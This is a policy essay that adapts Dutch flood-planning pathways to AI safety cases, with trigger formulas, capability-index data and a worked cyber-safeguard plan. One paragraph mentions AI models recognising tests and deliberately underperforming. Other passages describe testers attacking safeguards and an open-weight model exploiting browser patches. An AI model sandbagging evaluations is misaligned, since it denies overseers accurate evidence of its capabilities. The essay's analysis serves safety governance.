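The ranking of capabilities changed little under most of the team's decision rules, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28. Containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, or about nine. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative. They also acknowledge that a government can use the method to decide what to have ready, but not when to invest in it, because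 the method doesn't specify triggers. They recommend revisiting the scenarios at agreed signposts but don't choose any.

### When pathways are useful

The method's developers recommend pathways only when the uncertainty matters for the decision, the decision has lasting consequences, and existing policies are likely to fail within the planning period. Planners also need trends they can detect, alternatives they can switch to, and the ability to decide in stages. Pathways are most useful where early choices restrict later ones. Planners must also be able to carry out a new policy quickly compared with the rate of change. Whether they can do so for AI depends on the lead times in each case.

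AI easily meets the condition about uncertainty, since experts' forecasts differ enormously. But this uncertainty doesn't affect every decision. A developer should protect its most dangerous models from theft in almost any future, so it doesn't need an adaptive pathway for that decision. Whether to offer a model to everyone or only to vetted customers depends much more on what attackers turn out to be able to do.

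Safety cases can also fail soon enough to need replacing. An argument about attackers' tools might fail within months, while a dike lasts for decades. A developer could avoid the problem by withdrawing each model before conditions change. If it keeps selling old models, or uses the same argument for their successors, it needs a way to notice when the argument fails.

*Detectable trends* exist for some premises. According to Kolt and colleagues, the main measure of training performance improves fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computation, but the resulting abilities are hard to predict. Some changes outside the developer are also visible, such as the price of a hacking tool on a public market. Others are secret. A government that discovers a new way past a model's safeguards has good reason to hide it, whereas anyone can measure sea level. A developer could therefore attach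 trigger values to the premises it can observe. For the rest, it would need either frequent reviews or a safety case that doesn't depend on those premises.

*Prepared alternatives* are easier to find for misuse than for some other dangers. A developer can strengthen its filters, check customers' identities, limit access or withdraw the model. These measures are roughly in order of increasing cost, so the developer could arrange them in a pathway. If a plan relies on inventing safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, nobody knows how long they will take to develop or whether they are possible. The developer can still stop using the model if it is willing to bear the cost.

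*Staged decisions* are possible when a developer runs the model on its own computers. It can give access first to staff, then to vetted customers and then to the public, and check for problems at each stage. The early stages provide good evidence about accidents and ordinary faults but much less about attackers, because the developer has tried to exclude them. A premise about attackers can therefore appear sound until the last stage.

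*Choices that restrict later ones* are common in AI. If hospitals rebuild their procedures around a model, its developer will find the model harder to withdraw, even when the safety case has failed. The developer could reduce this lock-in by requiring hospitals to keep a fallback, much as Dutch authorities reserve land for future flood defences.

### Thresholds that change behaviour

Developers, attackers and perhaps AI models can change their behaviour when they know what others are measuring, whereas measuring sea level doesn't affect how fast it rises.

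Reuel and Undheim expect that a developer could avoid the European computing threshold by splitting one large model into several smaller ones. Flood planners have some experience with people changing their behavior in response to a measure. Owners build more houses behind a stronger dike, and engineers at a Dutch water company ordered equipment in parts to avoid a spending limit. One remedy is to use several signposts that are hard to evade together. For example, splitting a model gets around a limit on computation, but it doesn't help if regulators also test what the smaller models can do in combination.

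Attackers create a different problem because they can learn from a published trigger value what to conceal. Suppose a developer promises to re-examine its safety case when someone sells a program that gets past its safeguards in less than a week. The seller could stop advertising and deal only with trusted buyers. The developer could disclose the exact value only to an outside auditor, who could check whether the developer kept its promise, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. The developer could also rely partly on its own testers, whose results don't depend on what attackers reveal.

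Models may also distort measurements, for instance by recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Environment signposts have an advantage here, since underperforming on a test doesn't affect, for example, the price of a hacking tool. Tests of the model are still needed, because the safety case also depends on what the model can do.

Kolt and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, which is that a prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, forecasts of house prices can influence what buyers pay. A warning about cyberattacks might prompt companies to repair their systems, so the attacks never succeed and the warning looks like a false alarm. Anyone checking a trigger's accuracy therefore has to record how people responded to it. Otherwise, successful warnings will count as mistakes, and the developer may raise the trigger value.

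### Sudden jumps in capability

A signpost that changes slowly gives planners time to respond, but AI capabilities sometimes appear abruptly. Kolt and colleagues compare this to water freezing at a certain temperature. They give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a difficult mathematics test when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. Later models have scored far higher than o3.

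Some jumps in AI capability look less sudden when success is measured at each step of a task. Suppose a cyberattack requires 50 successful steps, and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. Its chance of completing the attack is its chance of succeeding at one step raised to the fiftieth power.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average number of successes in 20 attempts |
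|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 95% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 98% | 36% | 7 |
| 99% | 61% | 12 |

A tester who counts only completed attacks will probably see none when the model succeeds at 90% of steps, and about twelve when it succeeds at 99%. Measuring individual steps will show steady progress long before the attacks succeed. The Dutch similarly count alarms at the Maeslant barrier as well as closures.

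This works only if testers know which steps matter. A model might find a shorter route with ten steps, and a 90% chance of completing each step would already give it a 35% chance of completing all ten. Real steps also vary in difficulty, and a model may keep failing at one hard step until a new training method enables it to succeed.

Some changes outside the developer happen suddenly. For example, a competitor may publish a powerful model that immediately gives attackers a new tool. Under Dewar and colleagues' test for failures without warning, a developer may be able to wait for such a change before acting if it can restrict its own model within hours. If a new safeguard would take three months to build, the developer should build it in advance or restrict access until it is ready.

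### Models that nobody can recall

A model can be restricted only while somebody controls it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Anyone who downloads published weights, or steals unpublished ones, can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. On a pathways map, publishing the weights would be a line with no transfer stations, because the developer could not switch to restricting the model later.

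An external premise therefore has to hold for much longer in a safety case for publishing a model's weights. Suppose the premise has a 20% chance of becoming false in any given year. If the developer runs the model itself and reviews the safety case every three months, the chance that the premise fails before the next review is about 5%. If the developer publishes the weights and people use the model for five years, that chance rises to 67% over the five years. The developer can still notice the failure, but it can no longer withdraw the model.

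Flood planners try to postpone choices they can't easily reverse, such as building a barrier meant to last a century or more. A developer could similarly run a model itself for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. But until the weights were published, outside researchers would learn less from the model, and companies couldn't use it without depending on the developer.

A trigger can still be useful after publication if it prompts other people to act. For instance, if investigators find that criminals have adapted the model for attacks on water companies, the authorities could warn those companies and help them repair their systems. Dewar and colleagues would call this a hedging action. Mengesha's registry would be particularly useful here, because the developer can do little itself by then. But warnings won't help much if the victims need longer to protect themselves than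 the attackers need to strike, so the developer should find out which takes longer before it publishes.

### When the observer profits from seeing nothing

An AI developer that finds it has crossed a threshold may have to delay a product, pay for new safeguards or restrict sales, whereas the experts who monitor sea level for the Dutch government don't lose business when the sea rises. The developer also usually owns the data and interprets its own rules.

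Mengesha explains that companies may resist precise triggers even if they take the danger seriously, because a vague commitment preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a precise one limits what managers can do under pressure. Choosing and maintaining good signposts is also expensive. If a company cuts monitoring staff or funding, its live indicators can become occasional checks that come too late to serve as warnings. False alarms also create pressure to relax the rules.

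Dutch practice suggests separating the people who report a change from those who would have to pay for the response. METR's reviews of Anthropic move toward this separation, although Anthropic controls much of what METR can publish. Mengesha also proposes that a developer deposit a bond or buy insurance, and forfeit the money if it fails to act when its own trigger occurs.

The bond must be larger if inspectors are less likely to catch a breach. Suppose obeying a trigger would cost a developer 100 million dollars, and inspectors would discover one in four failures to obey. The expected penalty is a quarter of the bond, so obeying is cheaper only if the bond exceeds 400 million dollars. If better access to company data allowed inspectors to discover half of the failures, the bond would only need to exceed 200 million. A large bond also gives the developer more reason to write a vague trigger,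 so an independent reviewer should check the wording before accepting the plan.

### Rival developers and uncertain thresholds

A Dutch water authority doesn't have to worry about losing residents to a rival that spends less on dikes, but AI developers compete, and each may hesitate to spend more on safety or to delay a product if others won't do the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether knowing that a disaster would hurt everyone is enough to make people cooperate when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

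They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost 15 euros. The students first proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they would buy themselves, but these pledges were not binding. They then bought their chips in a single round.

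Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only a range centred on 150, within which every value was equally likely. A computerised wheel set the threshold after they had bought their chips.

The incentives change with the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after deducting the 5 cents that come back. If the possible thresholds span *W* chips, each additional chip within that range raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 1/*W*, which is worth 15/*W* euros to its buyer. Buying is therefore in a student's own interest only if

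15/*W* ≥ 0.95, or *W* ≤ 15.8.

The game-theoretic model that Barrett and Dannenberg used predicts that groups can cooperate when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips and will fail to when it is wider.

| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of a better chance | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15, if the chip completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
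| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 with certainty, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None with certainty, 1 of 10 with a chance of 7% | 18% |

The groups that faced a range of 140 to 160 could have guaranteed their safety with 160 chips. Each student would have spent 7 euros, received 8 euros back from the group's purchases, and avoided losing 15. All ten groups failed anyway. Even with the widest range, an additional expensive chip would have cost 1 euro and brought the group about 2. The students didn't follow the theory completely, since it predicted that they would buy no chips in the wider ranges and many bought the cheap ones.

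Mengesha uses this experiment to argue that developers need to know how others would respond. Mengesha also writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg report that only uncertainty about the location had this effect, and that uncertainty about the consequences made no difference in earlier work. In the wider ranges, a student would also have gained by buying fewer chips even when certain that everybody else would buy their share, so better information about other people's plans doesn't remove the temptation to buy fewer.

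Plans that developers file in the proposed registry with no penalty attached would resemble the students' pledges, which became less reliable as the range grew wider. The registry could help developers who already want to act if others do, but it would need the bonds, or something similar, for those who would rather leave the burden to others.

The experiment also suggests that better measurement may have little effect until it is quite precise. When the range shrank from 100 chips to 20, every group still failed. When it shrank to 10, four groups were certain to succeed and the rest had a fair chance. Similarly, tests that reduce disagreement about a dangerous AI capability might not change developers' behaviour if considerable disagreement remains. Still, vague knowledge of a threshold may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous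 climate change*, a review of such experiments, reports that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

The dividing line of 15.8 doesn't apply to AI companies, because it follows from the prices and losses in the game. The students were equals, played for small sums, and had no regulator. AI developers differ in size, deal with each other repeatedly, and can respond when a rival breaks its word, which may make cooperation easier. They can also gain a great deal by being first, while the students gained only the price of the chips they didn't buy. A developer may also believe that a disaster would mostly harm other people.

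The experiment also didn't test deep uncertainty, because the students knew that each threshold in the range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier threshold experiments also gave players known odds. AI developers don't even agree on the range. A developer that believes the danger is far away may see no reason to contribute, and the experiment can't show how others would respond.

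Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need enforcement when they can't locate a threshold precisely. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. In their own game, a modest penalty might have been enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, each expensive chip reduced the buyer's expected loss by 75 cents but cost 95 cents. If the other players were already buying their share, a fine of slightly more than 20 cents for each missing chip would have made it worthwhile for the last player to buy theirs too.

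Governments could do something similar for AI, because they can set an exact threshold for a penalty even if nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. They would first have to decide what counts as a developer's share. Chips are easy to count, but developers that spend the same amount on safety may achieve very different levels of protection.

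## An adaptive plan for one AI safety argument, worked through with numbers

No AI developer appears to have published a safety case with a tipping point, trigger values and a pathway of replacements. The plan below illustrates what one might look like. The developer and its tests, lead times and costs are invented. The capability scores of named models and the figures for the Dutch flood barrier used as a comparison are real.

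### Where the tests stop

The developer runs a powerful model on its own computers and sells access to it. Safeguards keep the model from helping with serious cyberattacks. Attackers can use other AI models to look for ways past these safeguards, and downloadable models suit them best because nobody can monitor or cut off their use. Before release, the developer therefore had skilled testers attack the safeguards with help from a model that scored 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No downloadable model was that capable yet, so the testers used one of the developer's unreleased models with its restrictions removed.

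Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the index by combining results from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When Epoch AI introduced the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

The safety case relies on the external premise that attackers can't download a model scoring above 165. Once somebody publishes such a model, the tests no longer represent what attackers can do, so 165 is the tipping point. The safeguards might still hold against attackers using a model that scores 170, but nobody has checked. This tipping point therefore marks only the limit of the evidence, unlike a flood barrier's, which marks where the barrier stops meeting its objective.

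### The trigger value

Suppose the developer needs six months to notice a new downloadable model, build better safeguards, retest them and put them into service. It has to start while the best downloadable model is still far enough below 165 to leave those six months. As with the decision point for a barrier, the developer subtracts the change it expects during the lead time:

trigger value = threshold − rate of growth × lead time.

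In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the scores of the best models of any kind were rising by 14 points a year. At that rate the trigger value is 165 − 14 × 0.5 = 158. If the top score among downloadable models is 157 and rises at the same rate, it will reach the trigger in a little under one month and the threshold in about seven months.

This assumes steady growth, but scores rise only when somebody releases a better model. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 157.9, so the developer does nothing, and the next one gains 5 points and scores 162.9. Only 2.1 points remain, which is less than two months of growth, and the developer needs six. To be safe against such a release, it has to subtract the jump as well:

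trigger value = threshold − rate of growth × lead time − largest expected jump.

With a 5-point jump, the trigger value is 153. A model that scores 157 has already passed it, so the developer should start work immediately.

### What downloadable models actually score

The assumed score of 157 is close to the real one. The table uses the data behind Epoch AI's September estimate.

| Date | Best downloadable model | Score | Best model of any kind | Score | Gap |
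|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | o1 | 142.7 | 9.6 |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 142.0 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 5.5 |
| End of 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 8.6 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 10.5 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 5.2 |

In these data, twelve models in turn held the record for downloadable models, from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3. A straight line fitted through them rises by 11.8 points a year, or about one point a month. The rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. It was just under 9 points a year from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GLM-5.2, but nearly 16 from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3.

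| Growth of downloadable models | Time from Kimi K3's launch until 165 | Trigger value | Trigger value with a 5-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points a year | 10 months | 160.5 | 155.5 |
| 12 points a year | 8 months | 159 | 154 |
| 16 points a year | 6 months | 157 | 152 |

At 12 points a year, Kimi K3 is below the simple trigger of 159 but above the cautious one of 154. At 16 points a year, the triggers are lower and Kimi K3 has passed both. The 5-point allowance isn't excessive, because two of the eleven steps between record holders were larger than that. Kimi K3 scored 5.3 points higher than GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 less than four weeks later. The other nine steps were smaller than 3 points.

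The allowance would have been useful if the plan had existed in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was 2 points below the cautious trigger that month, and Kimi K3 passed it a month later, 7.7 points short of 165. A developer using the simple trigger would still have been waiting at that point. One using the cautious trigger would have started then and finished in mid-January 2027, about seven weeks before the trend reached 165.

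By December 2026, downloadable models may already have overtaken the trend, which extends Kimi K3's score by one point a month and gives 162. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts a newer downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models. That would place it at about 165 on Epoch AI's trend line for the best models, although the highest score Epoch AI had measured 93 days earlier was 162.5. Another estimate starts from the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). According to Epoch AI, downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026. The same gap would put the best downloadable model at 166.

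These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The developer can download the model and have its own testers use it against the safeguards, so it shouldn't argue about which estimate is best. But even if the true score is only 162, about three months remain, and an unprepared developer needs six.

### The pathway

The developer has three alternatives to its present safeguards. It can strengthen and retest them, restrict the model's cybersecurity functions to customers whose identity it has verified, or withdraw those functions altogether. The next table assumes that the functions earn 10 million dollars a month and that downloadable models gain one point a month. The last column gives the score, including the 5-point allowance, at which the developer must start if it moves directly from the present safeguards to that policy.

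| Policy | Tipping point | Lead time | Cost | Trigger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present safeguards | 165 | None | None | None |
| Strengthen and retest | 172 | 6 months | $6 million once | 154 |
| Verified users only | 180 | 4 months | $3 million a month in lost sales | 156 |
| Withdraw the functions | None | 1 week | $10 million a month in lost sales | 160 |

The cheapest replacement has the earliest trigger. When Kimi K3 appeared at 157.3, the developer had already missed the cautious triggers for the first two replacements. Only withdrawal still had its full margin. If the developer keeps waiting, it may be left with only the most expensive policy.

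Strengthening the safeguards takes six months and raises the tipping point by 7 points, which is only seven months of growth. Without the jump allowance, the developer must start a second round at 166, a month after the first takes over, to have it ready by 172. With the allowance, it must start at 161, before the first round is finished. Dutch engineers would face the same overlap if the sea rose very fast. At 16 points a year, 7 points last just over five months, which is less time than a round takes, so the developer can't keep up by strengthening alone. It should then consider going straight to verified users, whose tipping point is 8 points higher.

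The developer therefore has to begin both the stronger safeguards and the identity checks in July. The checks are worth preparing even if the developer never uses them. Suppose spending 1 million dollars now would cut their lead time from four months to two weeks. If a downloadable model passes 165 unexpectedly, an unprepared developer has to withdraw the functions for an extra three and a half months, which costs 7 million dollars a month more than serving verified users. The preparation saves 24.5 million dollars in that case, so it is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above about 4%.

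The developer should also retest its present safeguards with a stronger model in the role of the attacker's helper. If they hold against a model that scores 174, the tipping point moves from 165 to 174 and the developer gains nine months without building anything. If they fail, it learns of the weakness before attackers can download a comparable model. The developer can run this test early because closed models are ahead of downloadable ones. Dutch engineers can't test the Maeslant barrier this way, because they can't raise the North Sea by half a metre.

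A reassessment might also find that the old argument matters less now. If a downloadable model can carry out the whole attack by itself, criminals have little reason to spend weeks getting past the hosted model's safeguards. To rely on this, the developer would need evidence that the hosted model isn't much more useful to criminals than the downloadable one.

### Shortening the lead time

The six months might consist of one month to notice and measure a new model, one to decide what to do, two to build safeguards, one and a half to test them and half a month to deploy them. The developer can do much of this before any trigger.

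| Prepared in advance | Lead time | Trigger value | Trigger value with a 5-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 159 | 154 |
| Authority to act | 5 months | 160 | 155 |
| Authority and safeguards | 3 months | 162 | 157 |
| Authority, safeguards and tests | 1.5 months | 163.5 | 158.5 |

If everything had been prepared, the developer could have waited even after Kimi K3 came out. Each month that preparation saves raises the trigger by one point, so there are fewer false alarms and more time to learn whether the change is real.

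Delegating authority costs little money. The board could decide now that a named safety officer must activate the reserve safeguards when a downloadable model reaches the trigger. The officer could also be allowed to withdraw the functions for up to a week without asking anyone. A mistaken withdrawal would cost about 2.3 million dollars. Managers may dislike this, but if they meet only after the trigger is reached, they will spend the lead time discussing lost sales.

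Safeguards built in advance are more expensive and can become outdated. A reserve designed against old types of attack may not help against a new one, so the developer has to keep testing it. The developer also has to resist using the reserve early to make the product look safer, because attackers would begin studying it and there would be nothing left to switch to.

The jump allowance matters less for a measure that takes only a few days. If a release passes 165 without warning, a developer that can withdraw its functions within a week is exposed for about a week, compared with six months for one that needs that long to act. The developer may also have some notice, although no rule requires companies to leave a gap between launching a model and publishing its weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched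 Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of its later model GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. During such a gap, a developer could test the new model through its maker's service and withdraw its own functions before anyone could download the weights.

### When the trigger comes too late

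A trigger is useless if the remaining margin is smaller than the growth during the lead time plus the expected jump. When Kimi K3 appeared, the margin was 7.7 points. Subtracting 5 for a jump leaves 2.7 points, or 2.7 months of growth. Any measure with a longer lead time had to start that day rather than wait for a trigger score.

The developer can use the same calculation before release to decide how far to test. With a six-month lead time, it needs a margin of at least 11 points, with 6 for growth and 5 for a jump. If the best downloadable model scores 157, the testers need a helper that scores at least 168. In July 2026, the best model in Epoch AI's data was only 5 points ahead of Kimi K3, so a developer without a stronger internal model could not have tested that far. It would have had to shorten its lead time or begin with verified users.

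If the developer planned to publish its own model's weights, it couldn't act on a later trigger, so the tests would have to cover every helper attackers might obtain while the model remained useful to them. At one point a month, three years of use would require a 36-point margin, about the whole gain from the first GPT-4 (126) to Claude Fable 5.

### The same calculation for the Maeslant barrier

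According to the Dutch researchers who studied rapid ice loss in 2020, the Maeslant barrier now closes about once in 15 years and would close three times a year after 1 metre of sea-level rise. They assumed that the port's limit is one closure a year. If closures increase by the same factor with each centimetre, the barrier will reach that limit after a rise of about 0.71 metres.

They allowed about 30 years to replace it. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, the trigger value is 0.71 − 0.004 × 30 = 0.59 metres. At 10 millimetres a year, a rate they thought possible from about 2050, it is 0.41 metres. If the sea rises slowly now and much faster later, both values are too high, because the decision will be due while the sea is still well below 0.41 metres. The correct trigger value depends on the average rate during the lead time, which lies in the future.

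AI developers have this problem too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, 6 points above the value that Epoch AI's September trend gave for mid-November. If downloadable models also start to improve faster, a trigger based on their past growth will be too high.

The next table compares lead time with the time remaining, using the researchers' dates for the barrier's limit. The barrier rows show the time remaining from 2026.

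| Case | Time remaining | Lead time | Lead time ÷ time remaining | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, limit in 2075 | 49 years | 30 years | 0.61 | 19 years |
| Barrier, limit in 2060 | 34 years | 30 years | 0.88 | 4 years |
| AI, assumed score of 157 and 14 points a year | 6.9 months | 6 months | 0.88 | 0.9 months |
| AI, Kimi K3 at launch and 12 points a year | 7.7 months | 6 months | 0.78 | 1.7 months |
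| AI, December 2026 if the score is 162 | 3 months | 6 months | 2.0 | 3 months late |

Relative to its lead time, the AI developer in the third row has the same amount of time as the Dutch government would have with rapid ice loss. AI changes far faster than the sea, but software can also be replaced far faster than a barrier, so rapid change doesn't by itself rule out the planners' method.

Both the Delta Programme and the invented developer need somebody to check the signpost between scheduled reviews, because the time to decide can be shorter than the gap between reviews. The Delta Programme reviews its strategies every six years but might have only four years to decide. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the invented developer has less than two months to decide.

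The two cases differ more in the size of their steps. Downloadable models were 13 points short of 165 before Kimi K3, which covered 41% of that distance in one release. Even at 10 millimetres a year, the sea covers only about 1.4% of the distance to the barrier's limit each year. New research can surprise the Dutch, as it did when it brought the earliest date for the limit forward by 15 years, but the sea rises slowly enough for them to check. An AI developer can lose several months of margin in a day, so it needs a larger allowance or a reserve it can use quickly.

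### Whether the score is a good signpost

The general score does reasonably well on measurability, the first of the five criteria that Haasnoot and colleagues apply to signposts. Anyone can look it up, and the developer doesn't produce it. But it is imprecise, with Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 running from 154.7 to 159.7. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 13% chance that the model had already passed 159 when its central score was 157.3.

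A model's score can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results arrive. Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 points in the September data and has 152 in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. In this plan, two points correspond to two months. The developer should therefore define the threshold as the current score of the helper its testers used, and recalculate the trigger whenever the index changes. It would have to get that unreleased helper scored on the same tests, or choose a public model of about the same strength as a reference.

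The developer can get an earlier signal by monitoring closed models, since downloadable ones tend to follow them. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in early 2026, or six if a downloadable model has to beat the older closed model's central score rather than come plausibly close to it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by 23 October Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 and two other closed models scored higher. The delay gives enough warning to a developer with a lead time of three months, but probably not to one that needs six.

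Reliability is the weakest point, because the general index is a poor measure of cybersecurity skill. It includes almost no cybersecurity tests, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, and a specialised model can score low overall while being very capable in its own field. A model's skills also vary between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but scored 164 on software engineering to Fable's 167. A developer worried about attacks on software might therefore rank Fable above Astra.

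Epoch AI also publishes a cybersecurity index, for which it added 34 specialised tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on the index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This index is closer to what the safety case needs, but the developer can't put its scores directly into the trigger formula because Epoch AI scales its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They therefore don't show how fast cybersecurity skills are growing, though the developer can still use the delay in months.

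Government testers have measured the same delay with their own tasks. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks, and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Earlier downloadable models had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model for cyberattacks at its release, but well behind the best closed American models. If the gap is closing, downloadable models are improving at cybersecurity faster than closed ones, and a trigger based on general growth could come too late.

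The score can also cause false alarms. According to Epoch AI, makers of downloadable models seem to tune them to public tests more aggressively, so a model may pass 165 without being as useful to attackers as the testers' helper was. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a week of testing, but much more if it leads the developer to withdraw a product, so the developer should use the score only to start preparation and testing.

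The decision to change safeguards should depend on a more direct measurement than index scores. Whenever a new downloadable model takes the lead in the general or the cybersecurity index, testers could spend a week attacking the current safeguards with it and record how long they take to succeed. Unlike either index, this test measures how much the model would help attackers against these particular safeguards. It takes more work than looking up a score, and the result depends on the testers' skill. It also can't be done until the model exists, so the developer still needs the scores to decide when to prepare.

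Direct tests are also more convincing. A manager who has to give up 10 million dollars a month will probably want stronger evidence than a 2-point rise on an abstract scale. A demonstration showing that testers got through in an afternoon is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a similar demonstration from October 2026, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly 1,000 dollars each.

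The remaining criterion is whether the signal reaches somebody who must act. At present nobody has to respond when a downloadable model passes a given score. The developer could change this by naming the safety officer in the safety case. If it has signed the European Code of Practice, it could also list this condition in its report to the AI Office: "a downloadable model scores at least as high as the helper used in our tests". It would then have to update the report if the condition came true. It should also list the earlier trigger value, because the Code doesn't require a warning before the justification fails.
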